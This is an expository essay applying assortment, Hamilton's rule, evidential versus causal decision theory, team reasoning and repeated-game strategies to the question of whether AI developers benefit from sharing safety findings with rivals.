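Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators. It equals a sharer's chance of meeting a sharer minus a withholder's chance of meeting a sharer. With random pairing in a large population, the two chances are equal, so assortment is zero. If each type meets only its own kind, assortment is 1.

Let x be a sharer's chance of meeting a sharer, and y a withholder's chance of meeting one. In the running example, a sharer always loses 1 and gains 3 if its partner also shares, so it earns 3x − 1 on average. A withholder gains 3 if its partner shares and loses nothing, so it earns 3y on average. Sharing therefore earns more on average when 3x − 1 > 3y, that is, when x − y > 1/3.

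In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, the philosopher Skyrms (2002) showed that, for any cost and benefit, cooperation does better when assortment times benefit exceeds cost. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who used it in the 1960s to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. The derivation uses the same calculation as the dominance argument, except that sharers and withholders have different chances of meeting a sharer.

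The table compares strong and weak assortment among 100 developers, half of them sharers, who deal with one another in 50 pairs. Under strong assortment, sharers meet other sharers 80% of the time, and withholders meet sharers 20% of the time. Under weak assortment, the figures are 60% and 40%.

| | 80% and 20% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Assortment | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pairs of two sharers | 20 | 15 |
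| Mixed pairs | 10 | 20 |
| Pairs of two withholders | 20 | 15 |
| Average payoff of sharers | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff of withholders | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Sharers earn more than non-sharers under strong assortment (0.6, above the threshold of one third) and less under weak assortment (0.2, below it). The average payoff across all 100 developers is 1 in both cases, because each sharer adds 3 to another developer's payoff and takes 1 from its own. Assortment changes only who gets the benefit. Under strong assortment, 80% of the benefits that sharers create go to other sharers.

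The chance that a sharer meets another sharer and the chance that a withholder meets a sharer can't vary independently, because each mixed pair contains one of each type. If the two types are equally common and sharers meet each other 80% of the time, withholders must meet sharers 20% of the time. If sharers were only a tenth of the population and still met each other 80% of the time, withholders would meet sharers only about 2% of the time.

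### Why this does not contradict dominance

In each of the ten mixed pairs under strong assortment, the withholder gets 3 and the sharer gets −1. With any given partner, a developer gets exactly 1 more by withholding than by sharing. Sharers still have a higher average because most of the 50 sharers are paired with other sharers, while most of the 50 withholders are paired with other withholders.

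This pattern is called Simpson's paradox. A hospital can have a better survival rate than its neighbour for both mild and severe illness, yet a worse rate overall because it treats a larger share of severe cases. Similarly, withholders do better than sharers with each kind of partner, but can do worse overall because a larger share of their partners are withholders.

So a sharer that switched to withholding but kept its partner would gain. Under strong assortment, its expected payoff would rise from 1.4 to 2.4. Dominance concerns the effect of that switch, while the assortment condition determines which type does better overall. A sharing population can therefore be evolutionarily stable even though each member could gain by switching while the others' choices stayed fixed. There is a separate dispute, about deliberation rather than selection, over whether a developer should treat its rival's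 choice as fixed when it thinks the rival resembles it.

The source of the assortment also matters. If sharers meet because they operate in the same place, one that stops sharing keeps its partners, at least for a while. If they meet because they look for one another, one that stops sharing may lose its partners as soon as they find out. Its decision would then affect who its partners are as well as what it shares, and the two-by-two table would leave out the effect on partners.

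### How the more successful strategy spreads

The standard model of selection in game theory is the replicator dynamics. A strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less, at a rate proportional to the difference. If q is the fraction of sharers, then

rate of change of q = q(1 − q) × (sharers' average − withholders' average).

The factor q(1 − q) makes change slow when either type is rare. In the running example, the difference between the averages is three times the assortment, minus 1, so it is 0.8 if assortment is 0.6 and −0.4 if assortment is 0.2. If assortment stays at 0.6, sharers grow from 10% of the population to 90% in about 5.5 units of time. If it stays at 0.2, they fall from 90% to 10% in about 11 units. The model doesn't fix the length of a unit, which could be a generation of bacteria or several years of competition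 between firms.

Assortment above one third also makes sharing evolutionarily stable. If nearly everyone shares and assortment is 0.6, a rare withholder meets a sharer only 40% of the time and earns 1.2, while the sharers earn about 2. Sharing can also spread when it is rare, because a rare sharer meets another sharer 60% of the time and earns 0.8, while the withholders earn about 0. With random pairing, as in the earlier example of 100 developers, withholders earned more than sharers in both cases.

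In an earlier paper, *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Skyrms proved a general version of the point. When encounters are correlated, selection can favour a strategy that another strategy strictly dominates. When correlation is perfect, so that every type meets only itself, selection must favour the strategy that does best against itself, provided there is a single best one. In the running example, sharers and withholders would then never meet, so the two cells with unequal payoffs don't matter, and the comparison is between 2 for mutual sharing and 0 for mutual withholding.

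The threshold is one third however common sharers are, but only because the costs and benefits of sharing in the running example simply add. Suppose the two developers' findings overlap, so that each gets 1 instead of 2 if both share, and nothing else changes. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but rare sharers now need assortment above one half to spread and above two thirds to take over completely. If assortment is 0.6, sharers increase when they are less than half of the population and decrease when they are more than half, so the population settles at an even mixture.

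The same calculation applies to the stag hunt, in which mutual sharing is worth 4. With random pairing, sharing spreads only if at least half the population already shares. Assortment of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 28%, and with assortment above 0.2, sharing spreads however rare it is at the start. If the assurance view is right about the payoffs, developers could escape the equilibrium in which nobody shares with a modest amount of assortment, less than a prisoner's dilemma would require.

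In 1971 Hamilton suggested a shortcut for such calculations, which is to add to each player's payoff a fraction of its partner's payoff, equal to how closely the two are related, and then see which choice gives the higher total. The shortcut works in the running example. A developer that counted half of its partner's payoff as its own would lose 1 by sharing and gain half of 3, so it would share. Assortment of one half gives the same answer.

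Skyrms shows that caring about a rival's payoff and tending to meet similar rivals do not always have the same effect. Suppose clones play a game in which T, R, P and S are 7, 3, 2 and 1. Clones always meet their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation wins. Adding the whole of the partner's payoff gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, and 8 to both players in a mixed pair. If these totals were the payoffs, the population would settle into a mixture of the two types, but clones never form mixed pairs.

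### Where assortment comes from

The condition doesn't depend on the cause of the assortment. Hamilton, whom Skyrms quotes, thought it made no difference whether altruists end up together because they are relatives, because they recognise one another, or because the gene that makes them altruistic also makes them prefer the same habitat. But the causes differ in how much assortment they produce and how long it lasts.

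**Kinship.** A full sibling of an animal with a rare gene for helping also carries the gene about half the time, while a sibling of an animal without it almost never does. Assortment between full siblings is therefore about one half. Suppose helping lowers the helper's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3. Selection then favors helping a full sibling, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 1, but not a half-sibling, because assortment is only one quarter and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 is less than 1.

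The nearest thing to kinship among companies is common origin. Staff who leave one developer to found another take habits and contacts with them, so companies with a common origin might have similar policies on sharing safety information. But founders often leave because they want to run things differently, as Anthropic's did when they left OpenAI, so common origin may make companies much less similar than it makes siblings.

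**Location.** If offspring settle near their parents, neighbours tend to be alike even if nobody can recognise relatives. But neighbours also compete for food and space, so a neighbour that receives help may crowd out the helper's own offspring. In simple models, this competition exactly cancels the advantage of helping similar neighbours. Similarly, developers that share a city, a legal system and a pool of staff may find it easiest to exchange findings, but they are also likely to be one another's closest competitors.

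Developers that share safety information could recognize one another by a visible sign and share only with those that display it. The sign has to indicate whether a developer will share, which is harder to observe than where it is based or who founded it. A published safety policy shows what a developer is willing to announce. A record of past sharing is better evidence, although it doesn't reveal findings the developer withheld.

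**Choice of partners.** Recognition is useful only if a developer can act on it, for instance by refusing to deal with a company it expects to withhold. Suppose developers meet at random, sharers never mistake one another for withholders, and a sharer that recognises a withholder walks away, leaving both with 0. If half of all developers are sharers, sharing does better than withholding once sharers recognise more than half of the withholders they meet. If nine in ten are sharers, recognising about 36% is enough. If only one in ten is, they have to recognise more than 83%.

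Refusal works less well than perfect matching when sharers are rare, because a sharer who walks away from a withholder may not find another sharer to deal with. Sharers therefore have a reason to form a club, where they can find one another without searching. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could have this effect, but only if companies that withhold stay out or have to leave, because a club that admits every large developer regardless of conduct produces no assortment among them.

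Repeated dealings can also produce assortment, as Sober argued in a 1992 paper, because players who return what they receive end up cooperating mainly with other cooperators.

### What limits it and wears it away

The argument depends on assortment being high enough, but gives no reason to expect that it will be. Withholders do better when assortment is low, and they gain from anything that brings them more sharers as partners, such as imitating the sign that sharers use to recognize each other. Under strong assortment, a withholder that passed as a sharer would meet sharers 80% of the time and earn 2.4, compared with 1.4 for a real sharer. Successful imitators would multiply until the sign no longer distinguished sharers from withholders. A sign therefore lasts only if it is harder for a withholder to display than for a sharer. Handing over a valuable finding before receiving one is such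 a sign, but a developer that does this takes the same risk that recognition was supposed to remove.

Assortment can also decline once sharing is widespread. Suppose that checking a partner's record lowers a sharer's payoff by 0.1. Checking is well worthwhile where withholders are common, but where everyone shares, a developer that checks gets 1.9 and one that doesn't gets 2, so sharers that don't check slowly replace those that do. This does no harm at first, but sharers that don't check meet partners at random, so assortment falls. Once it is below one third, any withholder that appears will do better than the sharers. The population could go through this cycle repeatedly, unless checking barely reduced payoffs or withholders remained common enough to make it worthwhile.

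A more basic difficulty in applying this argument to half a dozen developers is that a company cannot be its own partner. If three of six developers share, a sharer has two other sharers among its five possible partners, while a withholder has three. With random pairing, a sharer therefore has a 40% chance of meeting a sharer and a withholder has a 60% chance, so assortment is −0.2. Sharers then earn 0.2 on average and withholders 1.8. In a population of n, random pairing gives an assortment of −1/(n − 1), which is substantial in a small industry, though negligible in a large species.

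Large developers face a worse problem than random pairing, because they don't really deal with each other in separate pairs. If each of the six sends its findings to all five others or to none, every developer interacts with every other, and assortment is fixed at −0.2 however similar some of the companies are. Assortment can become positive only if sharers send findings to some rivals and not to others. This is a drawback when the findings concern safety, because the developer most likely to cause an accident may be one that the sharers have excluded.

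Assortment favours whatever works best between two players of the same kind, which is not always sharing. In the deadlock game, where sharing lowers a developer's own payoff by 4 and mutual sharing leaves each developer with −1, withholding wins under perfect assortment. Withholding is the efficient result in that game, but in other games more assortment can stabilise an inefficient one.

Suppose either of two developers can investigate a weakness at a cost of 1, and the result protects both and is worth 3 to each. If both investigate, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 3. The average payoff is therefore highest, at 2.5, when exactly one developer in each pair investigates. But when assortment is above one third, all developers end up investigating and get 2 each, because a rare developer that leaves the work to others too often meets another that does the same, and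 then neither investigates. The industry would do better if developers that investigate were paired with developers that don't. Some safety work is probably like this, since two companies gain little from running the same test on the same publicly available model.

### What would play the part of selection among firms

Companies do not reproduce, so assortment would make sharing common among them only if some other process turned a higher average payoff into a larger share of the industry. Imitation, investment and business failure could each do this, though none works quite like reproduction.

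A company that copies another's policy doesn't necessarily acquire its partners, and this can cancel the effect of assortment. Under strong assortment, a withholder sees that sharers earn 1.4 on average while withholders earn 0.6. If it starts to share but keeps its partner, its payoff falls by 1 whatever the partner does, and it would soon conclude that sharing doesn't work. Imitation spreads sharing only if the imitator can also change partners, for example by joining a club of sharers.

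Whether sharing spreads also depends on whom developers compare themselves with. When a sharer is paired with a withholder, the withholder always does better. If developers compared themselves only with the rival they were paired with, and copied any rival that was doing better, sharers in mixed pairs would become withholders and no withholder would ever become a sharer. Sharing spreads through imitation only when developers look beyond their own pair and see that pairs of sharers do better than pairs of withholders.

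Investors compare companies across a whole industry, and a company that grows with their money can keep the partners that made it successful. In this respect, investment resembles biological selection more than imitation does. But investors respond to expected profit, which may be only part of what the payoffs in the running example measure. If sharing mainly prevents harm to the public, it could be worth 3 to a conscientious developer and add nothing to its revenue. Investors would then favor the companies that withheld information, however strong the assortment.

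Luck is a further problem when there are so few companies. Suppose three sharers can each expect to earn 0.8 more than each of three withholders, but luck typically moves a company's result by 10 in either direction. The sharers would have the higher average only about 54% of the time, so an investor or a rival who watched them for a year would learn almost nothing about whether sharing earns more. Natural selection can act on small differences because it averages them over many individuals and generations, but the AI industry has few companies and changes too fast for a long record to stay relevant.

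Business failure would remove withholders only if they failed more often than sharers. A lawsuit over an accident that a shared finding would have prevented might have that effect, but the kind of catastrophe in Gan's model would not, because it would ruin sharers too. Even withholders that lost money might survive, because several leading developers are parts of large corporations, such as Google, Meta and Amazon, that can cover years of losses with income from their other businesses.

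## Whether similarity gives a deliberating developer a reason to share

Where assortment is above one third, sharers earn more than withholders and become more common. But a developer deciding whether to share a finding faces a particular rival and wants to know which choice will leave it better off. If the rival is very similar to it, the two will probably make the same choice, so a developer that shares will probably find that its rival has shared too. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to share.

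### Max and Moritz

Skyrms illustrated the disagreement in the 1994 paper on correlated encounters with two prisoners, Max and Moritz. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating, or inform on the other, which counts as defecting. Max's payoffs are:

| | Moritz cooperates | Moritz defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Max cooperates** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Max defects** | 1 | 0.6 |

Moritz's payoffs mirror these, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The two are so alike that, whichever choice Max makes, there is a 90% chance that Moritz makes the same one. Before deciding, Max thinks Moritz is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

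Max can work out his expected payoffs in two ways. If he uses the same probability, one half, for both of his options, he gets:

- from cooperating, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45;
- from defecting, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

If he uses the probability that Moritz cooperates given Max's own choice, he gets:

- from cooperating, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81;
- from defecting, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

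So he should defect according to the first calculation and cooperate according to the second.

The second calculation belongs to evidential decision theory, according to which people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed it in *The Logic of Decision*. The first belongs to causal decision theory, according to which people should choose the act whose effects they expect to be best. Moritz is in another cell, and nothing Max does now can change what Moritz does. A causal reasoner therefore uses the same probability that Moritz cooperates for both options, and defecting has the better expected outcome whatever that probability is.

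Cooperators and defectors would also earn 0.81 and 0.64 on average in a population where 90% of each type's partners were of the same type. Natural selection would therefore favor cooperation in that population, as evidential reasoning does in this game, while causal reasoning favors defection because it is the dominant strategy.

Evidential reasoning does not favour cooperation between players who are only slightly alike. By this reasoning, Max should cooperate only if the chance that Moritz matches his choice is above about 77%. In the running example, A should cooperate only if the chance that B matches A's choice is above two thirds.

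### Bad news and bad effects

If Max defects, he has grounds to think that Moritz has defected too. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it is a reason to cooperate. They often compare the situation to the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that the same genes might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was wrong about smoking, but if he had been right, smokers would have had more cancer than other people, and giving up would have removed a sign of the risk without lowering it.

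Barrett et al. (1999), reviewing a book by Skyrms, point out that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Fisher's case and Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets you a thousand dollars more, but people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer. According to Barrett et al., the standard diagnosis is that people who choose wrongly in such problems confuse cause and correlation.

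Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, diagnose the prisoner's dilemma the same way and report that most decision theorists reject evidential reasoning. On their account, if a player's defecting is a sign that the other player will defect, the sign is merely bad news.

Evidential reasoners can answer that they do better. Pairs like Max and Moritz who cooperate because they are alike earn 0.81 on average, and pairs who defect earn 0.64. Causal reasoners reply that each cooperator would have earned more by defecting against the same partner, which is also true. The two sides agree about every payoff and probability, so no experiment on how well each kind of reasoner does could settle the disagreement.

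### Jeffrey's amendment

Jeffrey came to think that the theory needed a further test, ratifiability. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. The test separates making a decision from carrying it out. A choice is ratifiable if, supposing you have finally decided on it, you expect to do at least as well by carrying it out as by doing something else.

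Suppose Max has decided to cooperate and now thinks there is a 90% chance that Moritz will too. Cooperating gives Max an expected payoff of 0.81, but defecting at the last moment would raise it to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, so cooperation is not ratifiable. If Max has instead decided to defect, he thinks there is only a 10% chance that Moritz will cooperate. Defecting then gives him 0.64 and switching to cooperation would give him 0.09, so defection is ratifiable. Jeffrey's test therefore gives the same answer as causal decision theory without using causal concepts.

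Cooperation is unratifiable only if Max learns nothing more about Moritz from his own last-minute change of mind. If the two were so alike that they changed their minds together, Max's switch to defecting would be evidence that Moritz had switched too, and cooperation could be ratifiable.

Similarity can still matter to a causal reasoner when the game is a stag hunt. In the earlier version, findings are useful only if both developers share, so A should share if it thinks the chance that B will share is above one third. Suppose A first puts that chance at 25%, then notices that its own managers are leaning towards sharing and, because B is so similar, raises its estimate to 80%. Sharing now has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, against 0 for withholding. A has treated its own leanings as evidence about B, much as it might treat a newspaper report, without supposing that its choice affects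 B's. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would not change A's decision, because withholding is better for A whatever B does.

### Whether evolved organisms resemble rational agents

Sober's contrast between selection and the rational player depends on the dominance principle, and Sober acknowledged that people familiar with Newcomb's problem might reject that principle. If evidential decision theory is correct, a rational organism that knew how often it met its own kind would cooperate in exactly the conditions where selection favours cooperators. Biologists could then still predict evolution by asking what a rational organism would do.

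Another defence of this habit keeps causal reasoning but changes what the imagined organism wants. In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) give each player the values in Hamilton's shortcut, which weight the partner's payoff by the assortment. They then check whether the equilibria of the resulting game match the outcomes of selection.

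The two match when costs and benefits simply add, as in the running example, where both favour sharing if assortment is above one third and withholding if it is below.

The table compares what selection does with what rational players would do if they had Hamilton's values. These don't match when the two developers' findings overlap. In the earlier version of that case, mutual sharing is worth 1 to each developer instead of 2.

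| Assortment | Outcome of selection | Equilibrium with Hamilton's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Nobody shares | Each shares 14% of the time |
| 0.7 | Everybody shares | Each shares 65% of the time |

Okasha and Martens found that a different set of values, from a 1979 paper by the biologist Alan Grafen, restores the match. Each value is a weighted average of the payoff the player would get if its partner made the same choice and the payoff it gets from the partner's actual choice, with the assortment as the weight on the first. When assortment is 0.4, for example, sharing with a partner who withholds is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, less than the 0 from withholding. Withholding is also worth more against a partner who shares, 1.8 compared with 1, so it dominates, in agreement with selection. When assortment is 0.7, sharing dominates.

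A player with Grafen's values acts as if its partner might copy it. Causal decision theorists object to a similar thought in Max, but here the imagined copying is part of a description of what the player wants, so the player isn't making a mistake about causes.

The result covers two-player symmetric games in a very large population where assortment stays constant as the population changes. If assortment changed, the organism's supposed goal would have to change with it, which Okasha and Martens think would make the exercise trivial. They leave open whether the result also holds with several partners or more realistic genetics. Paternotte (2020) applied their method more widely and concluded that a general quantity that individuals maximise is unlikely to exist.

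Even where this defence succeeds, it gives a developer no reason to share. A biologist may credit an organism with any goal that predicts its behaviour, because the organism need not have goals at all. But a developer already has goals, and the payoffs in the running example are meant to include all of them. The developer would share if it also gave its rival's payoff 60% as much weight as its own, but that is not one of its goals.

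### How much one developer's choice reveals about another's

Of these arguments, therefore, only evidential reasoning could make similarity a reason to share in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a developer that accepts this reasoning has a reason to share only if it is similar to its rival in the right way.

AI developers resemble one another. They hire from the same universities and from each other, their researchers read the same papers, and they train their models by broadly similar methods, so they will probably run into the same safety problems. The resemblance is weaker evidence about whether they will share what they find, because a few executives and lawyers may make that decision. If A shares because it has followed an argument about Max and Moritz, its choice is evidence about B's only if B's executives are likely to follow the argument too. If they are thinking about market share, A's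 choice is very little evidence of what they will do.

A developer that can observe its rival also learns less from its own choice. Suppose A knows only that B is similar, and puts the chance that B shares at 80% if A shares and 20% if A withholds. Sharing then has an expected payoff of 1.4 and withholding 0.6, so evidential reasoning favours sharing. Now suppose A reads B's published policy, talks to former employees and looks at B's record, and becomes fairly sure that B will share. A's own choice adds almost nothing to what it has learned, so it now puts the chance at 90% if it shares and 85% if it withholds. The expected payoffs become 1.7 for sharing and 2.55 for withholding, so A no longer has an evidential reason to share. In a stag hunt, the same evidence about B would have made sharing more attractive.

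Self-knowledge can have the same effect on A. In Fisher's imaginary case, the genes would presumably make cancer-prone people smoke by giving them a craving. People who had already noticed the craving would learn nothing more about their genes by lighting a cigarette. Likewise, if A is similar to B in having the same kind of people with the same inclinations, A can discover those inclinations before it decides. It may then learn nothing new about B from its final decision. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and some use it to argue that evidential and causal reasoning rarely lead to different choices outside invented examples.

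Two developers can also agree often without either's choice being evidence of the other's. Suppose A and B each withhold 95% of their findings, for unrelated reasons. They will make the same choice about 90% of the time, as Max and Moritz do. But B shares 5% of the time whether or not A does, so A's choice is no evidence of B's, and A should withhold on either theory. An industry in which nearly everyone keeps findings private would look very uniform without giving anyone an evidential reason to share.

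No published study appears to have measured how much more likely one AI developer is to share a safety finding when another shares than when the other withholds. Measuring this would be difficult because a researcher would need many occasions on which two developers each had a finding and chose without knowing what the other had done, including some where at least one shared. Findings that both withheld would mostly be missing from the data. Facts about the staff and methods that developers have in common can't replace such a study, because they don't show whether the difference in probability is 0.6 or 0.01.

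A developer's own impression of how similar its rival is would be unreliable. Gold and Colman describe social projection theory, which holds that most people expect others to behave as they do. If an executive who is inclined to share feels sure that a rival "thinks like us", this tendency may be the only reason.

A weaker resemblance could be enough in two ways. The first is if B can predict what A will do. Suppose B shares only if it predicts that A will share, and its predictions are right equally often whichever A does. If they are right more than two thirds of the time, evidential reasoning favours sharing for A, even if the two companies are otherwise nothing alike. But B has to be good at predicting a competitor's confidential decision, and has to want to share in return. By the dominance argument, B has no reason to, since it does better by withholding even when it predicts that A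 will share.

The second is concern for the rival. Suppose the numbers in the running example cover only a developer's own interests, and that A also cares one fifth as much about B's payoff as about its own. By sharing, A loses 1 and gains a fifth of B's 3, a net loss of 0.4. If A's sharing also raises the probability that B shares by 20 percentage points, evidential reasoning adds 0.2 × (3 − 0.2) = 0.56, where the 0.2 inside the brackets is one fifth of the 1 that B loses by sharing. The total is then positive, at 0.16. Neither the concern nor the resemblance would be enough alone. This is probably the most realistic form of the argument for developers, since many of their staff do care whether a rival's model causes harm, although the 20 points, like the other figures, are a guess.

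### Asking what "we" should do

People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma may be using team reasoning rather than thinking about evidence. In team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed, a player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" Gold and Colman explain that the player looks for the combination of choices that would be best for the group and, if there is exactly one, does its part. In the running example, the two developers' payoffs total 4 if both share, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does, so a developer that reasons as a member of the pair shares.

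The theory of team reasoning arose from a simpler game called Hi-Lo. Suppose A and B must each adopt one of two formats for incident reports. Each gets 2 if both adopt the better format, 1 if both adopt the worse one, and 0 if their formats differ. The right choice seems obvious, and in experiments almost everyone makes the equivalent choice. Yet standard game theory doesn't imply that they should make it. A should adopt whichever format it expects B to adopt, but B's choice depends in the same way on what it expects A to do. Caring more about B wouldn't help A decide, because their payoffs are always equal. Team reasoning avoids this problem by comparing combinations of choices, and the combination in which both adopt the better format is clearly best.

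Gold and Colman argue that a prisoner's dilemma also calls for team reasoning, because players who weighted both payoffs equally would only turn it into a Hi-Lo game. But equal weighting does not produce a Hi-Lo game with the payoffs they use (5, 3, 1 and 0) or in the running example. With equal weights, sharing in the running example is worth 2 rather than 1 if the other developer shares, and 1 rather than 0 if it does not. Sharing therefore dominates, and two developers who weighted payoffs this way would both share even if each still asked "what should I do?" Team reasoning matters for developers that do not value a rival's success as much as their own but might still see themselves as part of a group with it.

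Whether players see themselves in that way depends on what Bacharach called the frame, the set of concepts a player uses to think about the problem. A player whose frame lacks the concept "we" can't reason as part of a team. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that Bacharach expected the "we" frame to come to mind in games with strong interdependence. These are, roughly, games with an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other combination of choices. The running example qualifies, since both developers prefer 2 to 0. But a player may instead notice that the other could double-cross it, and this can keep the "we" frame from coming to mind. Bacharach saw framing as a psychological process, not something a player decides.

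Bacharach allowed for players who are unsure whether the other has adopted the frame. Let ω be the probability that a developer adopts it, and suppose that a developer that doesn't adopt it withholds its safety information. Whether a team-minded developer should share then depends on how the group ranks an outcome in which only one shares.

If the group adds up its members' payoffs, each finding that a developer shares raises the total by 2, whatever the other developer does, so a team-minded developer will share even with a rival that is certain to withhold, and accept −1 for itself. If the group instead judges an outcome by its worse-off member, mutual sharing counts as 2, mutual withholding as 0, and one-sided sharing as −1. The group's expected payoff when team-minded developers share is then 2ω² − 2ω(1 − ω). This is above zero only if ω is more than one half, so they should share only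 if they think the other developer is more likely than not to be team-minded. Bacharach used this kind of model to explain why substantial numbers of people cooperate and substantial numbers defect in one-shot experiments.

Sugden objected to a theory in which team members could knowingly make themselves worse off. In Sugden's version, players reason as a team only when they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will act on the same reasoning. A developer that reasoned this way would not share safety information with a rival it merely hoped was team-minded. Sugden also treats team reasoning as a choice, so a player could decline to reason as part of the team even if it were certain that the others would.

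### Why rationality may not require the "we" frame

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should cover whether the individual or the group ought to choose. An individual can see that a group it belongs to could bring about results the individual prefers to anything it could achieve alone. Gold and Colman doubt that this makes it a rational requirement to choose as part of the group. Instrumental rationality concerns how an agent can best achieve its goals, so we have to know who the agent is before we can work out what is rational.

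In the running example, A does best by its own payoffs if B adopts the "we" frame and A does not, since A then gets 3 instead of 2. A should adopt the frame too if it goes by the group's payoffs, but it has no reason to use those unless it already identifies with the group. Gold and Colman think the best arguments for doing so are moral ones. A utilitarian, for instance, might join whichever team would do the most good, but only because they already want to do good.

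They also deny that the individual is the only natural place to start. Economists routinely treat a firm as a single agent although it consists of many people, and an AI developer is a firm. If thousands of employees can act as "we", two developers could in principle do so as well. But a firm also has a common budget, a chain of command and contracts that reward employees for doing their part, and two rivals that adopt the "we" frame would have none of these.

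Safety researchers may adopt it more readily than executives, since those at different companies work on the same problems and often used to be colleagues. More than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that staff of rival companies are willing to speak as a group, at least about slowing down. Executives who answer to investors have more reason to think of "we" as the company, and years of public talk about a race probably make a double-cross easy to imagine. Nobody appears to have tested which frame these people use when they decide whether to pass on a finding, so any value of ω for them would be a guess.

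Under Sugden's stricter version, each developer also needs grounds for believing that the other will do its part. Gold mentions public acts of commitment and repeated experience of how others behave as possible grounds. In a single encounter, only a public commitment would be available, and a developer that meant to withhold information would also have good reason to make one.

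## Repetition and reputation: sharing today to be treated well tomorrow

AI developers usually deal with a rival more than once. If B withholds a finding this quarter, A can withhold one next quarter, which may leave B worse off than if it had shared. Withholding still raises a developer's payoff by 1 in any one round, but the prospect of retaliation can make sharing an equilibrium.

### How much the future has to count

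Suppose A and B play the running example repeatedly, with new findings each round. Each shares until the other withholds, then withholds forever. Whether this threat keeps both sharing depends on the continuation weight, w, which is how much the next round counts relative to this one. It equals the time discount factor multiplied by the chance of a next round. A developer that values a payoff next round at 95% of the same payoff now, and puts the chance of a next round at 84%, has a weight of about 0.8.

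If A goes on sharing, it gets 2 now, 2w from the next round, 2w² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − w). If it withholds, it gets 3 now and 0 in every later round. Sharing is at least as good when 2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, that is, when w ≥ 1/3. In any prisoner's dilemma the same calculation gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This assumes that B notices immediately. If B notices later, the threshold is higher. The table shows the present value of what A would lose if sharing stopped permanently after this round.

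| Continuation weight | Value of all future sharing |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 18 |

Withholding an ordinary finding gains A 1, so the threat deters A wherever the second number is more than 1.

Permanent withholding is a harsh penalty that also hurts the developer imposing it. At a weight of 0.8, B loses 8 by punishing A for a single lapse. The threat is credible in the sense that, once sharing has broken down, neither developer gains by resuming alone. But both would gain by agreeing to resume, and the threat deters A less if A expects B to agree.

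### Tit for tat

A milder strategy is tit for tat, which shares in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. It became famous in the early 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit for tat won the first tournament and then a second, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave readily and was easy to understand.

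Against tit for tat, each act of sharing lowers A's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, so sharing pays if 3w > 1. The threshold is one third, as it was for the threat of permanent withholding, because in the running example a developer gains the same amount by withholding whether or not its rival shares. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is one half for the threat of permanent withholding and two thirds for tit for tat.

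Tit for tat also has a credibility problem. Suppose B withholds once by mistake and then returns to copying A. If A retaliates, the two take turns withholding, and A gets 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, which is worth about 6.1 at a weight of 0.8. If A ignores the mistake, both go back to sharing, which is worth 10 to A. A does better by ignoring the mistake, so B has some reason to doubt that A would retaliate.

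Other strategies have since beaten tit for tat, which came fourteenth out of fifty in a 2005 tournament that closely followed Axelrod's rules. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) describes a rule that repeats its last choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If one of two developers using this rule withholds once, both withhold in the next round and then both share again. The offender gains 1 from withholding but loses 2 a round later, so the rule deters withholding only if the weight on the next round is above one half. Milder penalties let developers return to sharing sooner, but they deter only developers that care more about the future.

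### Many equilibria

A high weight makes sharing possible without making it likely. Mutual withholding remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts, because a developer gains nothing by sharing with a rival that will never share. According to a game theory result called the folk theorem, many other patterns are also equilibria when the future counts enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, mutual cooperation can occur in any fraction of the rounds, from none to all.

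Some of these patterns are unequal. Suppose A shares in every round and B only in every second round, and both know that any further lapse will end all sharing. A averages 0.5 a round and B 2.5. At a weight of 0.8, A still does better by continuing to share than by stopping, so a developer with a strong bargaining position could contribute half as much as its rival indefinitely.

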